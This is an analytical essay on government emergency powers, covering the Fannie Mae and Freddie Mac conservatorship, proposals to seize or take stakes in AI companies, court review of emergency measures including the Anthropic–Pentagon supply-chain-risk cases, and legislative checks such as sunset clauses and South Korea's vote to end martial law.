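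The restriction makes it harder for officials to favour particular companies. It also removes a tool they used within a day in 2008, so the next rescue of a single company may have to wait for Congress.

### Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac

Nine days before the AIG loan, the government announced that it had taken control of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two shareholder-owned companies that bought or guaranteed about half of American mortgages. The legal basis was much firmer, because Congress had passed a law that July letting a new regulator put them into conservatorship. A conservator takes over the powers of the directors and shareholders and runs the company, but the company still legally exists and its shareholders still nominally own it.

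The Treasury promised to cover the companies' losses. In exchange it took senior preferred shares, which paid a 10% dividend, and the right to buy 79.9% of the ordinary shares for almost nothing. The companies eventually drew about $191 billion. In 2012, as they returned to profit, the Treasury and the conservator changed the terms so that nearly all future profits went to the Treasury. By 2019 the companies had paid the Treasury about $301 billion, but under the terms none of this reduced what they owed on the original shares.

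Shareholders sued here too. In *Collins v. Yellen* (2021) the Supreme Court held that the conservator had acted within its powers, because the statute let it put the public's interests ahead of the companies'. In 2023 a jury awarded shareholders $612 million on a narrower contract claim, far less than the profits that went to the Treasury.

Both companies were still in conservatorship at the start of 2026, after more than seventeen years, although the Trump administration had talked about selling shares to the public. The government had meant the arrangement to be temporary, but the statute set no end date, and the Treasury had good reason to keep profitable companies it controlled. AIG's owners lost more of their company at the outset but had a functioning private firm again much sooner.

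### What the state would take from an AI company

A frontier AI developer is harder to seize than a steel mill, which can't be moved and which the government could run by ordering the managers to carry on.

An AI company's most valuable asset is its models' weights, which officials could copy onto government machines in hours. The company could keep using its own copy unless officials also forbade that. Trade secrets can count as property under the Fifth Amendment, so the government would owe compensation, but there is no established way to price a model that may be out of date in six months.

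AI companies often don't own the data centres they use. Anthropic, for example, relies heavily on Amazon's and Google's. If the government seized Anthropic, it would gain a claim on some rented computing power, but it would also enter a dispute with two much larger companies.

Keeping staff may be the biggest problem when a government seizes an AI company. The government cannot requisition researchers, who are free to resign and would have offers from other companies or countries. The seized weights would still work without them, which might be enough in a crisis lasting a few weeks, but the government would need most of them to build the next model.

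The Defense Production Act gives the US government some power to compel AI companies. The Act covers services as well as goods, and companies already sell access to released models and data-centre time, so an agency could probably require them to fill its orders for either first. In 2023, President Biden used the Act's information-gathering power to make developers report safety tests of their most powerful models. President Trump cancelled the requirement in January 2025.

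Weights are a harder case. Under the Commerce Department's rules, a supplier can reject a priority order for something it makes only for its own use and has not sold in two years. Developers of closed models sell access but not the weights, so many could try this defence. It is also unclear whether officials could use a priority order to make a company supply a model without its usual safeguards, because the company could argue that this is a different product, which it does not supply. The question was nearly tested in 2026, when the Pentagon threatened to use the Act on Anthropic. The Act is mainly a way to get things made and delivered, so it is poorly suited to stopping a model's release.

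The New Republic's *The Best Safeguard Against Artificial Intelligence Is the Constitution* (2023) reads the Act more broadly, as letting the president "conscript" any technology with a military use. That reading is hard to reconcile with the expiry of the requisition power in 1953. Its main proposal is milder than a seizure. The president would appoint non-voting directors to AI companies' boards, with access to all internal documents on AI development, under an order lapsing after a year unless renewed. The article argues that *Youngstown* would not prevent this because steelmakers were not building "a potential threat to the existence of the state". But the Court's 1952 decision did not make the president's power depend on how dangerous the product was, and Truman's lawyers had also argued that the nation's safety was at stake.

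If a president seized a frontier developer without a statute, the company would argue that the case falls in Jackson's last category, citing the power's expiry in 1953 as proof that Congress did not want presidents to have it. The government would answer that letting a power lapse is weaker evidence than Congress's refusal in 1947, and that Congress has said nothing about AI companies, so the seizure falls in the zone of twilight. The company has the better argument, because Congress has renewed the Act more than fifty times without restoring the power.

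The president's lawyers would do better to look for an existing statute. A surviving section of the Selective Service Act of 1948 lets the president order goods that Congress has authorized exclusively for the armed forces, and take over the plant of a company that refuses to supply them at a fair price. A seizure under that section would fall in Jackson's strongest category if a judge accepted that a model is one of the "articles or materials" it covers. That is doubtful, and the section would not help if the government wanted to put the model to civilian use or shut it down. A new statute would settle the matter and could set the compensation and the return date, as Congress did for the railways.

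Rescuing a failing AI developer would be difficult both politically and legally. In November 2025 OpenAI's chief financial officer suggested that the government might guarantee the company's borrowing, then withdrew the remark, and David Sacks said there would be no federal bailout for AI. Under Dodd-Frank the Federal Reserve could not lend to one failing developer, and its procedure for winding up financial firms would not apply. No statute provides for a conservator to run an AI company. Without an Act of Congress, a failing developer would probably enter bankruptcy, where the court's usual aim is to get the best price for creditors. A frontier model's weights would be among the assets for sale. The government can block foreign buyers on national security grounds, but it has no comparable power to block an American buyer with poor security.

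### Proposals for public ownership

The American government has recently been buying into healthy companies too. In August 2025 it turned about $9 billion of grants and other awards into a stake of roughly 10% in the chipmaker Intel. In June 2026, President Trump said he would meet AI companies to discuss similar ideas, in which "pieces could be given to the American public". *Trump eyes public stake in $850bn OpenAI as Sanders wants 50%* (Stan, 2026) reported that no legal mechanism for this existed. A company could still agree to give up a stake, and in July *OpenAI Discusses Giving US Government 5% Stake, Report Says* (Abdullahi, 2026) described one such discussion. At the $850 billion valuation Stan gives, 5% of OpenAI would be worth about $42 billion.

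The case for such stakes is that AI may move a lot of income from workers to shareholders, and a public shareholding would return some of it. Wilkins and Tucker (2026) argue in *How Public Equity Can Promote a Revived American Democracy* that critics of the recent deals have overlooked their civic benefits. Techdirt's *The Party That Screams About The Evils Of Socialism Wants To Nationalize* (2026) accuses Republicans of hypocrisy, which may be fair but does not show that public stakes are a bad idea.

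Conflict of interest is a better objection. If an administration that already influences model releases also owned shares in OpenAI, it would have a financial incentive to let OpenAI release a dangerous model and to delay a competitor's release. A company that needs the government's goodwill may also find it hard to refuse to sell it shares, which makes the company's consent doubtful.

Senator Bernie Sanders would go much further with his American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act, introduced in June 2026, which would impose a one-time 50% tax on large AI companies, payable in their own shares. According to the bill's summary, the tax would apply to companies with at least $200 million a year in AI-related revenue, and conglomerates would have 90 days to separate their AI businesses from the rest. The president would nominate seven commissioners from a list provided by Congress, and once confirmed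 by the Senate, they would vote the shares. His office's announcement, *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, argues that AI was built on "the collective knowledge of humanity", so the public should own part of it and be able to slow it down.

The payout is the weaker part of the plan. Paying 5% a year on $7 trillion would come to $350 billion, or about $1,000 per person. But Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) reports that the fund could not sell shares and would depend on the companies' dividends, and Sanders accepts that many AI firms are not yet profitable. Since private shareholders would get the same dividend on the other half of the shares, the companies would have to pay out about $700 billion a year. Critics quoted by The Center Square expect the bill to push AI companies abroad and leave American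 ones at a disadvantage. The bill has rules against moving offshore to avoid the tax, but they cannot stop founders from starting their next company elsewhere. The owners would also argue in court that taking half a company is a seizure without compensation, even if Congress calls it a tax.

A commission with at most four members from one party would be a better body to hold the voting shares than the White House. Its independence would depend on whether a president could fire its members, and the Supreme Court has been widening the president's power to remove officials. In *Collins*, where it also protected the conservator's decisions, the Court held that the president could dismiss Fannie and Freddie's regulator at will.

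Others want the state to own the companies outright. In *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (2026), Ackerman compares AI to a weapon of mass destruction and argues that a few very rich men should not control it. The comparison is reasonable for a model that can break into hospitals and power grids, since no country lets private companies keep nuclear weapons for their own use. Adam Thierer argues the opposite in R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), observing that every major technological revolution brings calls for central political control. That is a good reason to be suspicious of such calls, but AI may still be an exception.

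The cost and the loss of outside checks seem more serious. Buying OpenAI alone at $850 billion would cost more than the whole 2008 bank rescue fund. The government would still have to persuade the researchers to stay, and it would be regulating itself. A state-owned developer would have much less room than a private one to sue over an unlawful order or refuse to build something. The government also does not need ownership to get the control Ackerman wants over dangerous releases. The Commerce Department issued its June order without owning shares in Anthropic, and a clear statute could give that kind of power a firmer legal basis.

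How government ownership or control ends gets the least attention in this debate. AIG's rescuers could sell their shares once the company recovered, and the statute set a deadline for returning the railways to their owners. The Sanders bill would bar its fund from ever selling its shares.

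## Reviewing emergency measures in court

A company that objects to a seizure, or a person who objects to a lockdown, can ask a court to strike the measure down, as the steelmakers did in 1952. Judges who review an emergency measure can ask four things:

1. Did the legislature grant this power?
2. Do the facts support using it?
3. Is the measure proportionate, or does it go further than the danger requires?
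4. Should the court suspend the measure while the case runs?

Judges often have to decide whether to suspend an emergency measure before they rule on whether it is lawful, because a full case takes months or years. In the United States, they consider whether the challenger is likely to win, whether the challenger would suffer harm that a later victory could not repair, and how a suspension would affect the government and the public. A government that wins at this stage can often keep its measure for most of the crisis, even if it later loses the case.

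A court can accept the government's view that an emergency exists and still reject the measure. After September 11, Britain suspended part of its human rights obligations so that it could hold foreign terrorism suspects without trial. When the detainees' case reached the House of Lords in 2004, only one of the nine judges rejected the government's view that there was an emergency. But seven of the other eight ruled that the detentions were disproportionate and discriminatory, because British suspects who posed a similar threat remained free.

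### Two wartime detentions

Judges are most likely to defer on the facts, because officials have intelligence reports that judges usually lack. The two most criticised examples come from the Second World War.

In 1942 the US Army ordered everyone of Japanese ancestry to leave the West Coast, and the government confined about 120,000 of them in camps. Most were American citizens. Fred Korematsu, a citizen born in California, stayed near his home, and a court convicted him of disobeying the order. In *Korematsu v. United States* (1944), the Supreme Court upheld the conviction six to three. Justice Black, who later wrote the steel ruling, said courts must apply the "most rigid scrutiny" to restrictions on a single racial group, but he accepted the Army's claim that it had no time to separate loyal residents from disloyal ones.

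Justice Jackson dissented. He thought judges had no real means of testing a general's claim of military necessity. He feared the ruling more than the order because the order would end with the war, but the principle the ruling established would remain "like a loaded weapon" for any later official with a plausible claim of urgent need.

On the same day, the Court ruled unanimously for Mitsuye Endo, a citizen in one of the camps whose loyalty the government conceded. The justices avoided the constitutional issue and held that nobody had given the camp authorities the power to detain loyal citizens. The government lost this case over its legal authority, after winning the one in which the judges considered the Army's factual claims.

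In 1983 a federal judge threw out the conviction upheld in *Korematsu* because the government had withheld reports from the Supreme Court, including one from naval intelligence, that contradicted the Army's account of the danger. Congress apologised in 1988 and paid each surviving internee $20,000. In *Trump v. Hawaii* (2018), Chief Justice Roberts wrote that *Korematsu* was "gravely wrong the day it was decided", but his opinion upheld a ban on travellers from several mostly Muslim countries, largely by deferring to the president on national security. Justice Sotomayor wrote in dissent that the majority was repeating *Korematsu*'s reasoning.

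The British case *Liversidge v Anderson* (1942) concerned the wording of a regulation that let the home secretary detain a person if he had "reasonable cause to believe" that the person had hostile origins or associations. An earlier version had only required him to be "satisfied" of this, but ministers changed it after members of Parliament objected. The home secretary detained Robert Liversidge, who sued and asked for the reasons. Four of the five judges held that the home secretary did not have to give any, as long as he honestly thought he had reasonable cause.

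Lord Atkin dissented, calling his colleagues "more executive minded than the executive". He pointed out that having reasonable cause is different from thinking one has it, just as having a broken ankle is different from thinking one has a broken ankle. British judges later accepted his view. In 1979 Lord Diplock said the majority had been "expediently and, at that time, perhaps, excusably, wrong".

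Almost nobody now defends either wartime ruling, but judges rejected them only decades later, when the danger had passed and they could see the evidence. Judges in the next crisis, like the wartime majorities, will have to rule without knowing what officials have left out.

### The pandemic rulings

Hundreds of lawsuits challenged COVID-19 emergency measures in the United States. In *South Bay United Pentecostal Church v. Newsom* (May 2020), a church asked the Supreme Court to suspend a California rule that limited worship services to a quarter of a building's capacity or 100 people, whichever was lower. The Court refused by five votes to four. Chief Justice Roberts wrote that elected officials need broad latitude when the science is uncertain, and that unelected judges who lack expertise in public health should not second-guess them.

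Six months later, in *Roman Catholic Diocese of Brooklyn v. Cuomo*, the Court ruled the other way, again by five votes to four. The majority wrote that "even in a pandemic, the Constitution cannot be put away and forgotten," and suspended New York's limits on worship, which were 10 people in the worst-affected zones and 25 in the next worst. Shops and other businesses that the state considered essential had no such limits.

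The result changed between the California and New York cases because one justice was replaced. Justice Ginsburg, who had voted with California, died in September, and her successor, Justice Barrett, voted with the churches. The other eight justices stayed on the same side in both cases. This explains the votes more simply than the theory that judges defer at the start of an emergency and become stricter as it continues. New York's limits were also much tighter than California's, and Chief Justice Roberts thought they might well be unconstitutional. Time and the stricter rules may therefore have changed his view, but he voted against suspending the limits because the governor had already eased them for the groups that sued.

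The Biden administration's biggest defeats were about statutes rather than rights. In September 2020 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) banned many evictions, relying on a 1944 law against the spread of disease that mentions measures such as fumigation and pest extermination. In June 2021 the Supreme Court left the ban in place by five votes to four. Justice Kavanaugh, in the majority, thought the ban unlawful but noted that it would expire within weeks. The CDC then issued a new one. President Biden said that most legal scholars he had consulted doubted it would survive, but that the lawsuit would probably allow time to get rental aid to tenants. On August 26, when the bans had been in force for almost a year, the Court struck down the new ban by six votes to three.

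In January 2022 the US Supreme Court suspended a rule that would have required about 84 million workers at large employers to get vaccinated or take weekly tests. The workplace safety agency had issued it without public comment, using an emergency power to address grave dangers at work. Six justices thought COVID-19 was mostly a danger of daily life, not of work. The same day, the Court allowed a vaccination requirement for health workers because Congress had told the health secretary to protect patients in facilities that take federal money. Both rules addressed the same disease and relied on much the same medical evidence, so differences between the statutes mostly explain the different outcomes.

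### Emergency tariffs, and why governments lose over statutes

In 2025 President Trump declared national emergencies over drug trafficking and trade deficits, then imposed tariffs on most of the world under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act. He argued that those emergencies triggered the authority he needed (Hickey, 2026, *Supreme Court Rules Against Trump's Emergency Power Tariffs*). The Act lets a president "regulate" imports during an emergency but never mentions tariffs. On February 20, 2026, the Supreme Court held by six votes to three in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* that the Act did not authorise the tariffs.

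The Supreme Court could rule on the tariffs without deciding whether a trade deficit is an emergency. Roberts claimed for the Court only the ordinary judicial job of deciding what a law authorises. *A Legal Analysis of the Supreme Court’s Tariff Ruling* (Padfield, 2026) quotes him as saying, "We claim no special competence in matters of economics or foreign affairs."

That helps explain why so many of the best-known court defeats for governments have been over statutes, including the cases on the steel mills, the eviction ban, the workplace vaccine rule and the tariffs. Canada's government also lost largely because of a statutory definition. A judge who would hesitate to contradict a general about an invasion, or an epidemiologist about an infection rate, is confident interpreting a law. The law is also public, unlike an intelligence report, which the government can keep secret. Ruling on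 the statute is less confrontational too, because the legislature can still grant the missing power. Such cases come up often because an old statute rarely fits a new crisis and officials are tempted to stretch it.

Reading statutes is not entirely neutral. In the eviction and vaccine cases, the majority expected especially clear permission from Congress because the measures had such large economic and political effects. Lawyers call this the major questions doctrine, and critics object that judges decide for themselves which questions are major. In the tariff case, only three of the six justices in the majority relied on it. The other three thought an ordinary reading of the Act was enough.

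A government may also lose little when a court rules that it exceeded a statute. Two lower courts ruled against the tariffs in May 2025, but the Congressional Research Service (2026) notes that lower courts put both rulings on hold until the Supreme Court could decide, so importers kept paying for almost nine more months. Hours after the Supreme Court's decision, Trump announced a new 10% global tariff under a different law, though that law limits such tariffs to 15%, and to 150 days unless Congress extends them. The main weakness of this kind of review is that judges have very little to enforce if the statute is broad enough.

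### What the studies found

Leading cases may be unrepresentative, so two larger studies are useful. In *The Supreme Court During Crisis*, Lee Epstein and colleagues (2005) examined more than 3,000 civil rights and liberties decisions by the US Supreme Court from 1941 to 2001. Because differences in judges and kinds of disputes would distort a simple comparison of war and peace, they matched wartime cases with peacetime cases that were otherwise similar, for example in the Court's political leanings and the type of issue.

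The study found that during a war, the Court was roughly ten percentage points less likely to rule for the person claiming a right. This effect appeared in cases unrelated to the war, such as ordinary criminal appeals, but there was no evidence of it in cases about the war itself.

They suggest that judges in war-related cases stop trying to balance rights against security and instead ask whether Congress and the president followed the right process. This fits the steel and Endo rulings well, but their data do not test it directly. The study also had far fewer war-related cases, so finding no measurable effect in them is weak evidence that judges resist pressure in such cases. It covers only disputes that reached the Supreme Court, and many emergency measures end before that.

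Tom Ginsburg and Mila Versteeg (2021) titled their article *The Bound Executive* in reply to Posner and Vermeule's book *The Executive Unbound*. They studied what courts, legislatures and regional governments did during the early pandemic response in just over a hundred countries. In most of them, at least some of these institutions continued to check the executive. Courts insisted on proper legal procedure, judged whether restrictions were proportionate, and sometimes ordered governments to do more to protect people.

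Some courts acted quickly. Kosovo's Constitutional Court annulled restrictions on movement eight days after the government imposed them, because the health laws did not authorise them. It delayed the annulment's effect by two weeks so that the legislature could respond. In April 2020, a judge in Malawi suspended a lockdown before it began, after activists objected that it made no provision for the poor. The same month, Israel's Supreme Court ruled that the domestic security service could not keep tracking infected people's phones without a new statute.

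This is good evidence that courts and legislatures are not always passive in an emergency, but weaker evidence that they controlled what governments did, because a court can be active and still approve nearly everything. Pandemic measures are also unusually easy to review, because infection figures are mostly public, judges can compare their government's rules with those of other countries, and nobody has to reveal a secret source. A crisis over a frontier model might be more like a war in these respects.

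### How Anthropic and the Pentagon ended up in court

Two federal courts reviewed almost the same Pentagon decision in 2026 and reached opposite results. No emergency had been declared, but one of the two laws the Pentagon used let it skip advance notice to the company when there was an "urgent national security interest". The dispute therefore raises the usual question of how far judges should accept a claim of urgency.

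The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes how the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon began. Defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon signed an agreement with the company worth up to $200 million. That autumn the Pentagon asked Anthropic to remove all its usage restrictions and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that existing law did not account for what AI could do in surveillance.

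On February 24, 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth gave the company until 5 p.m. on February 27 to agree. If it did not, he said, he would designate it a "supply chain risk" and cut it off from government work, or he might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without restrictions. These threats are hard to reconcile, since the first implies that the company is a danger to national security and the second implies that it is essential.

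Anthropic refused on February 26. The next afternoon President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its technology. About an hour later, Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company. His formal designation, dated March 3, relied on two statutes:

- A law that Congress passed in 2010 covers the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or "otherwise subvert" a national security system. Companies can challenge its use in an ordinary federal trial court.
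- A law from 2018 covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" information technology. Challenges go straight to the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington.

Anthropic therefore had to sue in two courts, and it did so on March 9.

### Whether to suspend the designation

The California judge, Rita Lin, granted a preliminary injunction on March 26, which blocked the designation under the 2010 law. The government appealed.

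On April 8, in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the designation under the 2018 law. The three judges said the case raised "novel and difficult questions" but did not try to answer them. They accepted that Anthropic would probably lose money it could never recover, but called this a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company". They gave more weight to the prospect of judges managing how the military obtains AI "during an active military conflict". They did agree to hear the case quickly.

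The rulings conflict less than they seem. The California case also covered the government-wide ban and the order to contractors, which reached far beyond military operations. The D.C. Circuit was considering only Anthropic's exclusion from the Pentagon's own supply chain, and suspending that exclusion could have kept an unwanted supplier in military systems. But the judges described Anthropic's free-speech and fair-hearing claims as mainly financial, which made the harm to the company seem less serious. If the government was punishing a critic, other companies might also avoid criticizing it.

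### Two final rulings

In her final ruling on August 27, Lin ruled for Anthropic on nearly every claim. The D.C. Circuit ruled for the government, two to one, on September 25.

| | California, August 27 | D.C. Circuit, September 25 |
|---|---|---|
| What the statute covers | Adversaries who might sabotage or subvert a system | Anyone who might manipulate a product, whatever the motive |
| Anthropic's control over Claude | It cannot alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon has it | It shapes each new version through training |
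| Milder measures | No sign that the Pentagon considered any | The Pentagon could choose a "clean break" |
| Advance notice | Required, because the government showed no urgency | A chance to respond afterwards was enough |
| Free speech | The government punished Anthropic for criticising it | The Pentagon excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term |

The Pentagon's case rested mainly on a four-page memorandum in which Under Secretary Emil Michael warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during an operation. The company's restrictions had already stopped Claude from doing some tasks for government users, and one of its executives had questioned a contractor about Claude's use in a military operation. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that, according to press accounts in the court record, the operation was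 the January raid to capture Venezuela's president. A commander has reason to worry about software whose maker might object to a mission.

Anthropic answered that it had no "kill switch" or hidden access to Claude once the Pentagon was running it, and nobody contradicted its evidence on this in California. The D.C. Circuit replied that the military needs new versions and cannot rely on systems "trapped in amber". That is true, but the possibility of a flaw in a new version is a good reason to test it, and the Pentagon already tested each one before using it. The refusals at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention involved the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which had more safeguards. Before the designation, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had told the Pentagon that the company did not object to the operation.

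Lin's most persuasive evidence was the officials' own behaviour. On March 4, the day after the formal designation, Michael emailed Amodei about a contract, writing "I think we are very close here." Within weeks, agencies were discussing how to use Anthropic's new Mythos model for cyber defence. Lin concluded that officials did not act as if they feared sabotage, and that an "empty invocation of national security" does not entitle a government to punish its critics.

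In *Deference Should Follow Expertise, Not Pretext*, Tuli (2026) argues that courts must learn to tell genuine security judgments from pretextual ones. Her approach lets judges examine facts without pretending to be security experts. For example, a judge needs no technical background to notice that officials kept negotiating with a company they had just called an unacceptable threat.

The different statutes explain part of the disagreement. The D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower 2010 law. Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority, read "manipulate" in the 2018 law as covering any skilful control of a product, so Anthropic's intentions were irrelevant. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, in dissent, interpreted the word by its neighbours, "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function", and concluded that it required deception or subversion.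 Frazier (2026) argues in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* that Congress's debates also support a narrower reading.

The majority's reading of the word is possible in isolation, but it has strange results. Most software companies control what their products do and enforce licence terms, so the definition could cover any supplier whose terms the Pentagon dislikes. CCIA, a technology trade group that supported Anthropic in court, warns in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling lets officials use the law to coerce contractors. The law requires officials to find that milder measures are not reasonably available, but that requirement offers little protection if a court accepts a "clean break" so readily.

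The statutes can't explain why the two courts disagreed about free speech, because the First Amendment applied in both. Michael's memorandum listed the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" among the reasons the risk had grown, which makes the D.C. Circuit's answer harder to accept. But the contract dispute came first, and the Pentagon would quite possibly have dropped Anthropic over it without any public quarrel. The D.C. Circuit's conclusion is therefore plausible for the Pentagon's decision to stop using Claude, but it would be much less plausible for the wider ban that Lin reviewed, which cut the company off from agencies that had no part in the dispute.

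### How long review took

| Stage | California | D.C. Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Suit filed | March 9 | March 9 |
| Ruling on suspension | After 17 days | After 30 days |
| Oral argument on the merits | Not needed before the injunction | After 71 days |
| Final ruling by that court | After 171 days | After 200 days |

On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the decision gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The request was still pending in late November. Morse expects the court to grant it, because the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026). The designation under the 2018 law remains in force.

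Two hundred days was fast by the standards of American litigation, and the D.C. Circuit had deliberately hurried. But in MacAskill and Moorhouse's compressed century, roughly the same time would separate the discovery of fission from the first atomic test. Anthropic announced Mythos and released Fable 5 between the filing and the D.C. Circuit's ruling, so the judges were deciding about a product that had already changed. The lawsuit over the June export order never got that far, because the government lifted the order first. Judges know least when they make the early ruling on whether to suspend a measure, but if AI progress speeds up much further, that ruling may often be the only one that arrives in time to matter.

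## Limiting emergency powers with expiry dates, legislative votes and oversight bodies

Unlike courts, legislatures can restrain emergency powers without waiting for a lawsuit. They can vote to end an emergency or cancel a measure, which is called a legislative override. They can write a sunset clause into the law, so that a power expires on a set date unless they renew it. They can also appoint a body to monitor how officials use the power. A sunset clause puts the legislature in a much better position than an override does, because the executive has to find a majority to keep the power instead of legislators having to find one to end it.

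### The National Emergencies Act after *Chadha*

Under the US National Emergencies Act, a president can declare an emergency and renew it each year without a vote in Congress. The 1976 version required each house to meet every six months to "consider a vote" on ending the emergency. It also let Congress end the emergency at any time by a majority vote in both houses, without the president's agreement.

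Congress now treats the six-monthly review as optional and has almost stopped holding it. The Congressional Research Service's *National Emergencies Act* (2025) found that a Senate committee reviewed the Iran emergency twice in 1980, under Frank Church, who had helped to shape the law, but found no public record of another such discussion until 2005.

Congress lost its power to end an emergency by its own vote because of a dispute over a student visa. Jagdish Chadha had overstayed his visa, but in 1974 an immigration judge let him remain because deportation would cause him extreme hardship. The law allowed either house of Congress to reverse such decisions, and in December 1975 the House reversed this one without debate or a recorded vote, using a resolution that members had not seen in print.

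In *INS v. Chadha* (1983), seven of the nine U.S. Supreme Court justices ruled for Chadha. Six of them reasoned that a congressional vote changing someone's legal rights is legislation, so both houses must pass it and the president must have the chance to veto it. Justice White wrote in dissent that the decision was a "death knell for nearly 200 other statutory provisions", which included one in the National Emergencies Act.

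Congress amended the Act in 1985, so that ending an emergency now takes a joint resolution, which the president can veto. Before then, 218 representatives and 51 senators could end an emergency if every member voted. Overriding a veto takes 290 and 67, so a president can now keep an emergency going with the support of only 34 senators. Senator Charles Mathias, who sponsored the amendment, argued that it made little practical difference, because Congress and a president who disagreed would reach an impasse either way. But the emergency now continues during such an impasse, whereas under the original Act Congress could have ended it.

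In the tariff case, Justice Gorsuch argued that courts should hesitate before finding a broad presidential power in an old statute, because the president who receives the power can also veto any attempt to take it back. Amar (2026) endorses this argument in *The future of the Major Questions Doctrine*.

The Iran war shows how little a congressional vote now achieves without the president's signature. Congress modelled the National Emergencies Act's procedure on the War Powers Resolution of 1973, which still lets both houses order an end to unauthorised fighting by a vote the president cannot veto, though *Chadha* probably made such an order unenforceable. In June 2026 both houses passed one for the first time, directing President Trump to withdraw from hostilities with Iran. Just Security's *How Congress Can End Trump's Iran War and Prevent the Next One* recounts that he refused, declared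 a ceasefire over and resumed bombing. On November 19 the Senate rejected a further resolution by 51 votes to 48, Congress's 21st vote on the war, according to Xinhua's *U.S. Senate Republicans block war powers resolution seeking to end Iran war* (2026).

Just Security recommends cutting off funding, as Congress did in 1973 to stop the bombing of Cambodia. A president can veto a spending ban too, but needs Congress to fund the rest of the government and so has more reason to bargain.

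### Votes on the border wall and the tariffs

Congress first seriously tested the amended procedure in 2019. President Trump declared an emergency at the southern border on February 15, after Congress had refused most of the money he wanted for a border wall. The House voted 245 to 182 to end the emergency, and the Senate agreed by 59 to 41. Trump vetoed the resolution the next day. The House then voted 248 to 181 to override him, 38 votes short of the required two-thirds. Both houses passed a second resolution in September, which Trump also vetoed. The override failed in the Senate, by 53 to 36, and the emergency continued.

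Only one such resolution had become law by early 2025. President Biden signed it in April 2023, ending the COVID-19 emergency a month earlier than his administration had planned.

The tariff emergencies of 2025 showed that party leaders can also prevent a vote. The Act gives a committee 15 calendar days to report on a resolution and the full house three more to vote, which is supposed to let a minority force a vote. Roll Call's *House majority rules when a calendar day isn't what it seems* (2025) explains that House Republicans avoided these deadlines in March 2025 by passing a rule under which the days did not count as calendar days for this purpose. They did the same in April for the global tariffs. In 2021, when Democrats controlled the House, they switched off the fast procedure entirely to block a vote on the COVID-19 emergency.

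The Senate could still vote to end the emergencies behind the tariffs. In April 2025 it voted 51 to 48 to end the one used for the tariffs on Canada, but a similar measure on the global tariffs failed in a 49 to 49 tie. In the last week of October it passed three resolutions in three days: 52 to 48 on Brazil and 50 to 46 on Canada (Washington Times, 2025), and 51 to 47 on the global tariffs (NTD, *Senate Passes Bill to End Trump's Global Tariffs*, 2025). The House did not have to take up any of them because the days leading to a required vote were not being counted.

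The House ban on floor votes to end the tariffs had lapsed by February 2026, and Republican leaders tried to renew it until July 31. Roll Call's *House rejects rule that would block floor votes to end tariffs* (2026) quotes Thomas Massie, one of the three Republicans who helped defeat the proposal, complaining that it "literally says a day is not a day". The day after the proposal's defeat, the House voted 219 to 211 to end the Canadian emergency. Nine days later, the Supreme Court ruled the tariffs unlawful.

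The prospect of a veto probably makes members of Congress less willing to oppose the president even in the first vote. *The House Votes to Rein in Trump's Canada Tariffs*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, reports that many House Republicans privately opposed the tariffs but voted to keep them. A member who expects a veto gains nothing practical from voting against the president and may lose a primary election over it. The vote counts therefore understate how many members disliked the policy.

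Some legislators want to require the president to win a majority in Congress to keep an emergency in force. One bill in the U.S. Congress would have ended any emergency after 30 days unless Congress passed a law approving it. Rep. Roy's *Article One Act* (2026) would require the same kind of approval for each yearly renewal. Either house could then end an emergency by doing nothing, and the president could not prevent that with a veto, though he could veto the reform itself.

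### How South Korea's assembly ended martial law

At about 10:30 p.m. on December 3, 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law in a surprise television address. He accused the opposition of paralysing the government and sympathising with North Korea. More specifically, he complained that it was impeaching members of his cabinet and obstructing his budget. Human Rights Watch (2024) notes that the constitution allows martial law only in "war, armed conflict, or similar national emergency".

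The Korea Times (2025) reports that the National Assembly voted to end martial law at around 1 a.m., about two and a half hours after the declaration. All 190 members present voted in favour. Soldiers started to leave within minutes, and Yoon formally lifted martial law before dawn.

Article 77 of the constitution made this possible by requiring the president to lift martial law if a majority of all members of the legislature demand it. South Korea has a single legislative chamber with 300 seats, so 151 votes are enough. The president has no veto, and the members did not have to wait 15 days for a committee. If the constitution had required two-thirds of all members, as it does for impeachment, the 190 votes would have been ten short.

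The rule would have had no effect if members had been unable to meet. Yoon's military commander had banned all political activity by decree, including the Assembly's, according to CSIS's *Yoon Declares Martial Law in South Korea*. Soldiers entered the building with orders to arrest political leaders and stop the vote. Members pushed past police and soldiers to get in, and the 67-year-old speaker, Woo Won-shik, climbed a fence. Inside, parliamentary staff barricaded the chamber, according to DW, while protesters and aides blocked soldiers at the doors. Woo still insisted on following the correct procedure, which made it harder for Yoon to call the vote invalid.

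Many soldiers also moved slowly or avoided using force, and South Korea's Constitutional Court later gave this as one reason the vote to end martial law succeeded. The leader of Yoon's own party condemned the declaration within the hour, and 18 of the party's members voted to end martial law, although the opposition held a majority and did not need their votes. If Yoon's party had controlled the Assembly, the outcome would have depended on how many of its members were willing to defy him.

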